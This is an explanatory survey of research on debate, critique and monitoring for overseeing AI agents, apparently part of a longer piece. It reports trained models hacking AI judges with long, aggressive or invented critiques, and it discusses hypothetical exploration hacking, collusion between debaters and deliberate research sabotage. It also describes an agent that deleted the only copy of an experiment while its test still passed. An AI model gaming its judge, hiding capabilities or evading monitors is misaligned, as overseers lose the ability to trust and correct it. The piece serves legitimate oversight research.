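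With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table gives the peak accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. The researchers calculate a 99.87% chance that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure also depends on a ceiling from a single training run.

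The steady accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. They see only the reward, which keeps climbing after accuracy has started to fall. However, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of the training went to the proposer. Slower learning can itself delay reward hacking, so it may explain some of the steadiness.

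The sample debates show how a critic can help. In one, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic objected in fewer than 100 words that no positive numbers give that value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic raised a false objection to a correct solution about a geometric sequence, and the judge checked the steps and dismissed it. Both verdicts depended on the judge checking the arguments itself, which Elasky and colleagues also found necessary.

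Simpler remedies did not work. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. In preliminary runs with an untrained critic, or with rules that allowed a draw, debate did no better than having no critic.

#### Persuasion carries over to new problems

Models usually do better on the problems they trained on than on new ones. This gap in reward was large when models were rewarded for correct answers, but much smaller when the reward came from the judge's verdicts. The two gaps differed even more when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems.

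Their explanation is that exploiting a weakness in the judge works on nearly every problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only a few. If they are right, a model could learn a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere. For a hospital, removing the records that doctors are known to misread would help only if that removed nearly all the records they misread.

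### Critics that fool the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early runs with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, the proposer gets almost no reward whether its answer is right or wrong, so the reward no longer helps it learn mathematics.

The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Accuracy was similar with all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. The team concludes that with current models and protocols, a critic trained this way will hack the judge unless something restrains it. The team's successful results come only from debates with a restrained critic.

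One reason for the imbalance is that the critic goes second, so it can fit its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will stand up to any attack. Telling the critic to be honest made no difference by the end of training. Under one set of instructions, which told it to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early on, but it ended up rarely confirming them and behaving just like a critic told to attack.

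The word limit also restricts what an honest critic can explain. In the dosing case, the critic can use its 150 words to quote the filter, say that it removes 60 patients, and point to the records that show why they stopped treatment. But it could not show in that space that 1,000 choices, each defensible, together bias the result towards a lower rate of harm. Because the critic can reason privately at any length, it might find such a fault and still have no room to explain it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and want protocols, or better judges, that allow longer critiques.

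A further experiment suggests that the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than it could convince the judge which were which. The researchers kept the solutions fixed and used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to label solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Either way, training on verdicts doesn't automatically teach a critic to convey a real fault to a weaker judge.

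The mathematics problems may also have made the judge's task harder than necessary. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, but a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. A valid objection therefore didn't show that the answer was wrong, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, one refuted claim is enough to decide the winner.

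### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

The team repeated the experiment with a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. This judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a critic slowed this down, and giving the proposer an extra turn to answer the critique slowed it further. With that extra turn, accuracy came close to the standard judge's accuracy with a critic alone. The standard judge gained nothing from the extra turn.

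The debates were poor. The critic regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer replied in capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides. Some of these tactics would be easy to prevent. In the New York experiment, for example, software checked the debaters' quotations, and the same check would have stopped the critic from inventing quotations here.

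In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and make them convincing. At first it did, though it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training soon overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy recovered to about the level of the ordinary runs, probably because solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the weaker judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, but the proposer's accuracy still rose.

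This result is encouraging but, as the researchers say, the test was fairly mild. An instruction at the top of a prompt is easy to train away, but it may be harder to remove a goal that a model acquired in earlier training and has a reason to hide.

### Why similar experiments gave different results

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran at about the same time. They also trained a model on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, and they compared debate with two other methods, training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse.

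The Google DeepMind team attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could solve most of their problems before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. To leave room for improvement, they limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. A critic has few real errors to find when most solutions are right, so it may have had to invent them. The Google DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models, which still had much to learn in both roles.

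That explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. Google DeepMind's critic also fooled the judge when its critiques had no word limit. It kept trying to when they had one, but the limit seems to have made it succeed less often.

Instead of training the model, Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-*n* sampling, which takes less compute. The model writes several versions of a speech and submits the one that does best with the judge. Like training, this favours speeches that please the judge, but it leaves the model unchanged. According to the Google DeepMind team, Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic added little.

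Best-of-*n* may understate both the benefits and the harms of training, because it can only choose among speeches that the model would already write. If the model almost never writes a good critique, choosing the best of 20 won't help much, whereas thousands of training steps might gradually make good critiques common. Similarly, a critic that writes in capitals once in a thousand attempts would hardly ever do so among 20 samples, but training could make this bad habit routine.

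None of these experiments used human judges, and the mathematics problems had clear answers. The Google DeepMind team expects judges to find persuasive or sycophantic arguments harder to resist on what it calls fuzzy tasks, such as open-ended research or judgments about values. Developers also most need a method like debate for these tasks, because no program can check the answers.

### A safety case for an AI researcher

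In 2025, Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to prove to show that a system trained with debate was safe to use. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

In their example, an AI company uses an agent to do AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back a document like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, for instance an agent that reports false results. By an honest agent they mean one that gives correct answers. The argument has four steps:

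1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

#### Has the agent really learned to win?

Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a critic might have a decisive objection to a false research result but never raise it, to hide it from people. The reward would stop rising, so training would appear to have finished, but the critic would still be holding back the objection.

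The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward. One idea is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further against it. If the proposer's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't relying on a weak opponent. Another is to measure how much a trusted model improves when it picks the best of many attempts, which gives a minimum for what the agent should be able to discover in training. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain a robust guarantee, and they expect to need new methods for examining a model's internals. They also admit that their focus on exploration hacking is mostly a hunch and that training might fail in other ways.

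The Google DeepMind experiment provides some evidence on this step by having proposers and critics from different stages of training debate each other. The critic showed no clear improvement after about 25% of training, and the proposer showed none after about 40%. The team found no sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. But a model that was holding back would also appear to stop improving, and accuracy stopped rising below the level achieved with correct answers.

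The guarantee also matters because debate only works if the two systems are trying to beat each other. If they would rather help each other than win, they can agree to deceive the judge. The team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* responds that training begins with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and then rewards them for opposing each other. This argument depends on the starting model, so a developer would also need evidence that it is not already misaligned enough to collude.

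#### Does winning mean being right?

A developer can't check the second step against correct answers, because none are available for the questions that matter. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. This procedure would be impractical to run. The developer would have to show that debate gives almost the same answers as the procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

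Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part. To deal with them, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which requires conclusions that small errors in the subclaims wouldn't change. Buhl and colleagues have no evidence that research questions usually have such conclusions, and leave that part of their diagram blank. If they don't, the protocol gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Guan and Hou later had little success training small models in this form of debate.

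The second part depends on good human input. In the sketch, an AI model imitates human judges, so the developer has to show that people judge the small claims well and that the model copies their judgments accurately. Systematic errors are the main concern, because they reward the same false claim every time. Trial debates in mathematics could reveal some of these errors, but people might make different ones on questions without clear answers. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and the tactics Google DeepMind's models learned suggest they are right.

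Debate can also fail when a debater uses an ambiguous word in different senses in two subclaims. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate can't, because the judge sees only one subclaim. And some true conclusions may be impossible to support step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may be right that a project will fail but have no argument for it beyond having seen many similar projects.

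#### Keeping the agent honest in use

An agent that behaved well in training may behave differently once it is working on real questions. In the sketch, debates therefore continue to assess every answer and action, and the developer keeps regularly updating the agent with the same rewards. A version of the model trained to look for false claims also debates the final research paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

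The last step is partly a calculation of the chance of sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset, sabotage takes at least five bad actions, and bad actions occur independently. The chance of sabotage is about 0.4% if 0.1% of actions are bad, and about 56% if 0.5% are. The developer therefore needs to measure the error rate precisely and give a convincing estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take.

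It is generous to assume that an agent's errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues suppose that an agent could save its errors for when the judge can't catch them, and make each one as harmful as possible. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from building up errors across runs, though copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. The argument also applies only where no single action can do serious harm.

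Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. The Google DeepMind results strengthen the case that training with debate can improve answers, but they do not close the largest gaps. The experiment did not test for exploration hacking, used no human judgments, and did not split claims into subclaims.

### Learning what the judge will accept

The proofs about debate describe players who already know which arguments the judge will accept. A model in training has to learn this from the verdicts, and it may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the theory has largely ignored this learning problem.

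Lechner and colleagues study a simplified version of debate in which questions with two possible answers arrive one at a time. The proposer picks an answer and the two sides argue. Both sides then learn the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer. The researchers count all the proposer's wrong answers, including those the judge approves.

One of their examples shows why the critic's goal matters. The same question comes up in every round, and the proposer can support its answer with either of two arguments. The judge always reaches the truth after hearing the strong argument, but adopts whatever answer the critic supports after hearing the weak one. At first, neither side knows which argument is strong.

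If the critic always agrees with the proposer, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument will win every round and never change. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. If the critic always objects, the average is at most 1.5.

The agreeable critic is clearly bad, but it scores as well as any other on one common measure, how often a critic loses in the worst case. In that case, the proposer always has the correct answer and an irrefutable argument for it, so every critic loses every round. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure regret, which excludes rounds the critic could not have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The Google DeepMind team achieved a similar effect by comparing several critiques of the same solution, so that conceding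 a wrong answer earns less than successfully objecting to it.

Debaters sometimes learn faster by cooperating than by competing. In another example, the right answer is easy to learn, but the argument that proves it changes unpredictably from one question to the next. Opponents who try to minimise their regret can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, however long they continue, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

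Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating systems. But their cooperating debaters have the right answer as their goal from the start, and developers use debate because nobody knows how to give a model that goal. Rewarding debaters for joint success could also lead them to tell the same lie, as Irving and colleagues noted.

Their last result concerns judges who make mistakes. Suppose the best possible learner would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, then on some problems every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for *k* false ones, the number of mistakes need not be much larger than *k*.

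For example, a judge who is wrong in 1% of 10,000 rounds gives 100 wrong verdicts. If *d* is 10, the learner could make around 1,000 mistakes, leaving constant factors aside, which is an error rate of 10%. More training would not bring the rate down to the judge's 1%. Lechner and colleagues also describe a method for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average, so the number of mistakes can't grow much faster than this. These are worst cases, and most real problems may be easier. But the debaters in their analysis don't seek out the judge's errors, and AI systems trained to win may do so.

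## Subtle faults and long chains of action

Most tests of critique and debate have asked a judge about a single answer that is either right or wrong. An agent that rewrites a company's software, produces a research result or carries out a plan over several days takes hundreds of actions, and there is often no known answer to check its work against. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that a person can't approve every action in advance if the agent works unattended. The person usually sees the finished work and some of the steps that led to it.

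How much an explanation can help depends on where the fault lies. It may lie in one detail, like the line of code that excluded the 60 patients, or only in how several harmless-looking steps combine. The fault may also depend on consequences that nobody has observed yet.

### A fault in one detail

To see a fault in one detail, a person needs to know what the agent did, what it should have done, and how the difference affects the result. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI monitors can provide this information. A monitor here is a critic that reads an agent's work and picks out the decisions a user should check. In one example, similar to the dosing case, dropping incomplete records can change which people an analysis describes.

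One test used 100 software projects in which the code departed from the written requirements in five places but still passed the existing tests. For instance, a program that should count only exact matches might also count answers with a similar meaning, so its score would measure something different. Eight models read the requirements and the code, and their explanations of the discrepancies scored between 0.13 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tool that groups related evidence and links it to its source raised most of these scores only slightly. Scores for finding the right lines of code rose more, from a range of 0.26–0.56 to 0.41–0.71. Other AI models graded the explanations, so those scores are approximate.

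Another test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitors saw only what came before the objection. Without the tool, they cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. Sun and colleagues also compared sessions by length for three of the models. The average fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest.

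Critics are improving quickly at finding isolated errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors AI checkers find in papers that evaluate public policies. In July 2026, the best model found 99% when each paper contained a single error. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30%. The 99% figure covers only the types of error in the benchmark and doesn't count false objections, which the paper measured with an earlier model.

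Once a critic has found the detail, one critique is usually enough to explain the fault. Sun and colleagues added their review tool to a coding agent and gave it five research tasks. In one, the agent's score had risen because samples derived from the test data had entered the training data. The review traced those samples to their source, and the agent told the user and kept the original version. In another, a new method had beaten an old one, but the two had unequal search budgets, so the gain couldn't be credited to the method alone. Without the review, the agent disclosed neither problem. Five chosen cases can't show how often this works, but both explanations are short and a person can check them.

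Debate helps when the agent has a possible defence, such as a line in the hospital's instructions that allows the filter. Decomposition finds the fault only if one of the subquestions covers it.

### Harmless steps that do harm together

Suppose the dosing agent's code contains no filter for incomplete treatment. Early on, the agent labels patients "inactive" if they have had no prescription for 90 days, because this helps it find duplicate records. Two days later it keeps only the active patients, since it takes "inactive" to mean that a patient has left the hospital's care. Either step would be reasonable alone, but together they remove the patients who stopped the drug because it harmed them.

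An explanation of this fault has to show both steps and point out that the label changed meaning between them. A reviewer who judges each step separately will approve both. Similarly, *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes agents that expand their role or rewrite their goal through actions that each look plausible. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the whole run with the original request.

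*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on long runs. It covers 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and people marked the first mistake in each. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually.

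Even when a run had a first mistake, AI judges usually missed it. The best of six leading models identified the exact step in 27% of the faulty software runs and 32% of the faulty computer-use runs. Allowing an error of three steps either way raised the best results to about 49% and 54%. A much smaller model trained on labelled runs did better than the large ones, so part of the difficulty may be a lack of training. Checking the end of a run helps little, because the last step looked correct in 84% of failed software and computer-use runs.

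Removing the suspicious steps may not remove the fault either. *The Horizon Gap* describes an experiment in which training a model on agent runs that included hostile actions made it behave worse, even when the researchers deleted every hostile action before training. The model had learned from something spread through the remaining steps, which no critique of a single step would have revealed.

Ordinary decomposition handles such faults poorly, because every leaf claim can be true. Someone could add questions about how steps interact, but a run of 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. In a debate, the judge doesn't have to search through these, because the opponent names the two steps that conflict. The doctor then checks whether "inactive" means the same thing in both. The opponent still has to find the pair, and if the harm comes from a thousand small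 choices, the dispute can turn into an obfuscated argument.

Comparing the end of the process with the beginning is sometimes easier. The doctor can see from the totals that 60 patients are missing without knowing which steps removed them. This works only if the fault changes a total that someone thinks to compare.

### Consequences nobody has observed

Now suppose the agent counted everyone correctly, but the new dose slowly damages the kidneys. Symptoms appear after three years, and the hospital's records cover only two. The code and tables are all correct, yet the hospital should not adopt the rule.

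An explanation would have to give the doctor a forecast and reasons to believe it. A critic could point out that the agent followed no patient for longer than two years, or that a related drug caused kidney damage later on. The doctor can check both claims. In a debate, the agent could reply that the related drug breaks down differently in the body. Decomposition could separate how the drug works from how common the damage would be. These methods may improve the doctor's estimate, but they don't replace the missing data from the third year.

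Seeing what happens after an action can considerably change how it is judged. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an AI judge scored the steps agents took in multi-step tasks, one of which involved heating a mug before putting it in place. When the judge saw only what had happened up to each step, it gave 0.79 to putting the mug down too early, 0.23 to going to the microwave and 0.20 to opening it. It scored the microwave steps higher as it saw more of the run. Such hindsight can improve the reward in training, but it comes too late to stop the action being judged.

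For some actions, waiting to see what happens is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note from a member of UK AISI's alignment team, suggests that this may slow safety research in particular. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it and measure the result, but safety researchers can't safely give a powerful system the opportunity to cause a catastrophe to find out whether it would.

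### A test on sabotaged research

Research projects can contain faults of every kind described so far, and an AI system that wanted to mislead its developers could add them on purpose. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) reports early results on whether debate helps an AI judge tell sabotaged AI safety projects from genuine ones, a task that people do poorly.

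Debate gave little or no improvement over a judge working alone. A procedure closer to decomposition looked more promising. It had many AI investigators work in parallel, each searching for one narrowly defined kind of sabotage. It scored about 0.09 AUROC higher than the lone judge, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The judge gives each project a suspicion score. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged project has a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1. Ten sabotaged and ten genuine projects make 100 pairs, so a judge who puts 70 pairs in the right order has an AUROC of 0.70. A gain of 0.09 would be nine more pairs. With so few projects, the typical chance error at an AUROC of 0.70 is about 0.12,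 which is larger than the gain.

In Elasky and Nakasako's code and logic tests, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either procedure. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. Debate might fail to help a judge of research for the same reason if neither debater notices the sabotage. Yudelson and colleagues describe their project as ongoing, and better debaters might change the result.

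Narrow questions also have drawbacks. If each of 50 investigators independently has a 2% chance of wrongly accusing a genuine project, there is a 64% chance that at least one will accuse it. Somebody then has to check the accusations. The investigators can also miss a fault that no single question covers, such as the two meanings of "inactive".

### Errors that flawed judgment lets through

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) argues that research by AI agents could be dangerously wrong even without sabotage, where an AI system deliberately misleads people. The paper examines a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Under this plan, each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe.

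The plan has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next system is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. This requires what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people make systematic errors in judging. One is deciding how much evidence an honesty test provides about a system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Another is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

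Training on human approval makes the errors in such work harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes nine-tenths of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 8 noticeable errors and 20 hidden ones remain. The reports have fewer errors, but reviewers now catch only 29% of them instead of 80%.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect hidden errors. Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make and no reviewer would look for. They produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Some of the agents' arguments may eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow.

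The conclusion can be wrong even when every study is correct. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a new system is scheming, and ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study would always give that result if the system were safe, and half the time if it were scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, they count as only one study, and the chance falls only to 33%. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and the connections between studies are harder to trace when there are more of them.

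Science usually recovers from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not get the chance to recover, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

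Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate and decomposition solve the problem. A doctor can check whether a patient stopped treatment, but a subquestion such as "how relevant is this experiment to the new system?" still takes judgment, and experts may disagree about it. Splitting a question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody has shown that they are for this kind of research. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and the researchers know of no satisfactory protocol for combining them. They suggest, among other things, having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would be the score.

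Bowkis and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often such errors occur. Some alignment work already has clear criteria. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce known problems such as sycophancy and deception. Their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. Methods were scored on benchmarks chosen in advance, so the agents had no human reviewer to mislead. The more safety research takes this form, the less the argument applies. But someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure what matters, which is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

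### Many small harms or one large one

How good a check has to be depends on how much harm one action can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, an essay from 2021, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, and *k* the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The setting is low-stakes if

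ρ × *k*

is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose an agent suggests 100 appointment times a day, a bad suggestion wastes at most five minutes, and developers retrain the agent every week. Then *k* is 700, and the agent can waste at most about 58 hours of staff time before they correct it. In a high-stakes setting, a single action can do serious harm, as when an agent deletes the only copy of the patient records.

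Suppose a monitor catches 5% of an agent's bad actions and each catch is independent of the others. If the agent takes 100 bad actions, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

The monitor is very likely to expose an agent that does harm gradually over many actions, because it has many chances to catch it, but it has only a 5% chance of catching an agent that takes a single disastrous action. For this reason, the debate safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched covers only low-stakes settings.

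The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the monitor flags 5% of good actions, an agent that takes 100 good actions will also get at least one flag 99.4% of the time, so a flag is no evidence against the agent. The table shows what a reviewer would find among the flags after 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad.

| Share of good actions flagged | Bad actions flagged | Good actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
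|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 10 | about a third |

In the top row, the reviewer would do as well by picking actions at random. Current AI judges do better than that, but not by much on long runs. The figures from Rahman, Kim and colleagues imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs and about 55% of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% and 17%. Even if a critique or debate finds no new faults, it can help by showing the reviewer which flags are right.

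The 99.4% also depends on the catches being independent. If the monitor catches either all 100 bad actions or none, as it might when they are all the same kind, the chance of catching the agent falls to 5%.

More checks can help with a single disastrous action, but a 95% chance of catching it would take 59 independent monitors of this quality, and monitors built on similar models are not independent. Making the action less disastrous is more practical, for instance by keeping backups or requiring a person's approval for deletions. Rahman, Kim and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75% of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and the automatic test still scored the run as a success.

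A setting can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Retraining corrects an agent only if someone can recognise its bad actions, and for some decisions the evidence appears years later.

The hospital can lower the stakes of the dosing rule by trying it on a few patients first. If the true rate of serious harm is 2.5%, a trial with 50 patients has a 28% chance of showing no serious harm. With 200 patients that chance is below 1%, but on average five of them will suffer serious harm. Neither trial would reveal kidney damage that takes three years to appear, unless the hospital waits that long.

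## The point at which explanation stops working

A trial reveals kidney damage only after it has happened, but the agent might have been able to predict the damage from the start. A model that forecasts patients' blood tests may have to track the state of their kidneys, even if nobody asks it about kidneys. The doctor could then approve a harmful rule even though the system recommending it already contained the information that would have changed her mind.

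### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this situation with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and machines. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate these forecast videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence with the best-rated video.

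Some sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. People would rate that video highly. But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, or it couldn't have forecast what the camera would show afterwards.

Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. Christiano, Cotra and Xu would also rather not depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for such plans. They want to train another part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's calculations. If the reporter answers "no" when someone asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, people can reject the plan without knowing how the theft works. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical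 report*, Cotra wrote that a solution should work even when humans cannot understand how the theft is carried out.

This requires less than debate does, because the person needs only a true answer, not the reasons for it. The hard part is training the reporter to answer truthfully.

#### Two reporters that look the same in training

People can only train the reporter on situations they understand. They might let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter for correct answers. At least two kinds of reporter would do well. A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

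The two agree as long as people can tell what happened. They disagree about a theft that nobody can see, as a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets out:

| Camera shows | What happened | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A diamond | A thief took it | Yes | No |

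Training gives no reason to prefer the direct translator, since both reporters answer every training question correctly. If the people who wrote the training answers made any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistakes.

One later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator gives different answers in situations that look alike on camera. But a reporter could earn that reward by making its answers partly random. *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that the problem is especially hard when the system's model of the world is very different from a person's. Translation is easy if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space and the person wants to know whether the diamond is in the room, but much harder if the predictor relies on quantities people have no concept of.

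#### Helping people to understand more

Christiano and his co-authors also considered using AI to improve people's understanding. With better help, people could answer harder questions correctly, and a reporter that imitates a poorly informed person would get some of those questions wrong in training. Critique, debate and decomposition could all provide this help.

In their counterexample, gradient descent (the automatic process that adjusts a model to fit its training data) may find useful patterns faster than people can explain them scientifically, even with AI assistance. The reporter could then learn to imitate a very well-informed person and still fail to report a theft that such a person would miss. Developers could restrict their systems to patterns that people have had time to understand, but this might make the systems much less capable.

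Debate has the same difficulty. An opponent that knows about the theft can tell the judge that the camera is wrong. If it can add that the reading on the pedestal's weight sensor changed at 2:14 a.m., the judge has something to check. But if it believes the camera is wrong only because a learned pattern usually predicts well, the judge hears two confident assertions and has no way to choose between them. In 2023, Anthropic described the aim of its debate framework as letting the judge learn anything that the stronger debater "could fully justify", which excludes knowledge that a debater has but can't justify.

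### An overseer who knows what the system knows

Christiano had earlier used the word "universality" for what an overseer would need here. An overseer is universal if it knows everything the systems it oversees know. The overseer can be a person together with all her AI helpers, so she needn't know it all herself.

One test for universality is whether learning the system's beliefs would ever give an informed person a reason to abandon the overseer's. Suppose the assisted doctor puts the chance of kidney damage at 2%, while the system's internal calculations imply 30%. If the 30% would change the mind of someone who understood both estimates, the doctor was missing something. But if she had already traced the 30% to a badly calibrated machine in one laboratory, she would have good reason to stay at 2%, so an overseer can be universal and still disagree with the system.

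Nobody has shown that a person helped by debate or decomposition is universal in this sense. If gradient descent outpaces assisted science, she is not universal. But she doesn't need to know everything the system knows to make a particular decision, because much of it may have no bearing on whether the action is harmful.

### A dosing rule based on a pattern nobody can state

Suppose the hospital scores dosing plans by patients' kidney tests after 30 days. The agent recommends adding a second drug for some patients, whom it identifies by a faint pattern across 300 measurements. It correctly predicts that their test results will be excellent, but the drug improves the results without protecting the kidneys.

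The doctor asks whether the plan will damage anyone's kidneys. A direct translator answers yes, while a human simulator answers no because a doctor would conclude that from such good results. Both gave correct answers throughout training, when the hospital used only cases its doctors understood.

If a critic has learned how the drug affects the kidney test, it can explain the fault in one sentence, and the doctor can order a different test. If it has learned only that patients who match the pattern tend to do badly on this combination, it can't explain why. Splitting the pattern into 300 measurements would give the doctor 300 numbers that each look normal.

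She could still test the critic's prediction. Suppose it predicts serious harm in 8% of the patients who match the pattern and 2% of the others, and another hospital has given the same combination to 300 matching patients. She would expect about 24 cases of serious harm there if the critic is right, and about 6 if the pattern doesn't predict harm. The critic has to pick out the matching patients before anyone looks at the outcomes, or it could choose the ones who did badly.

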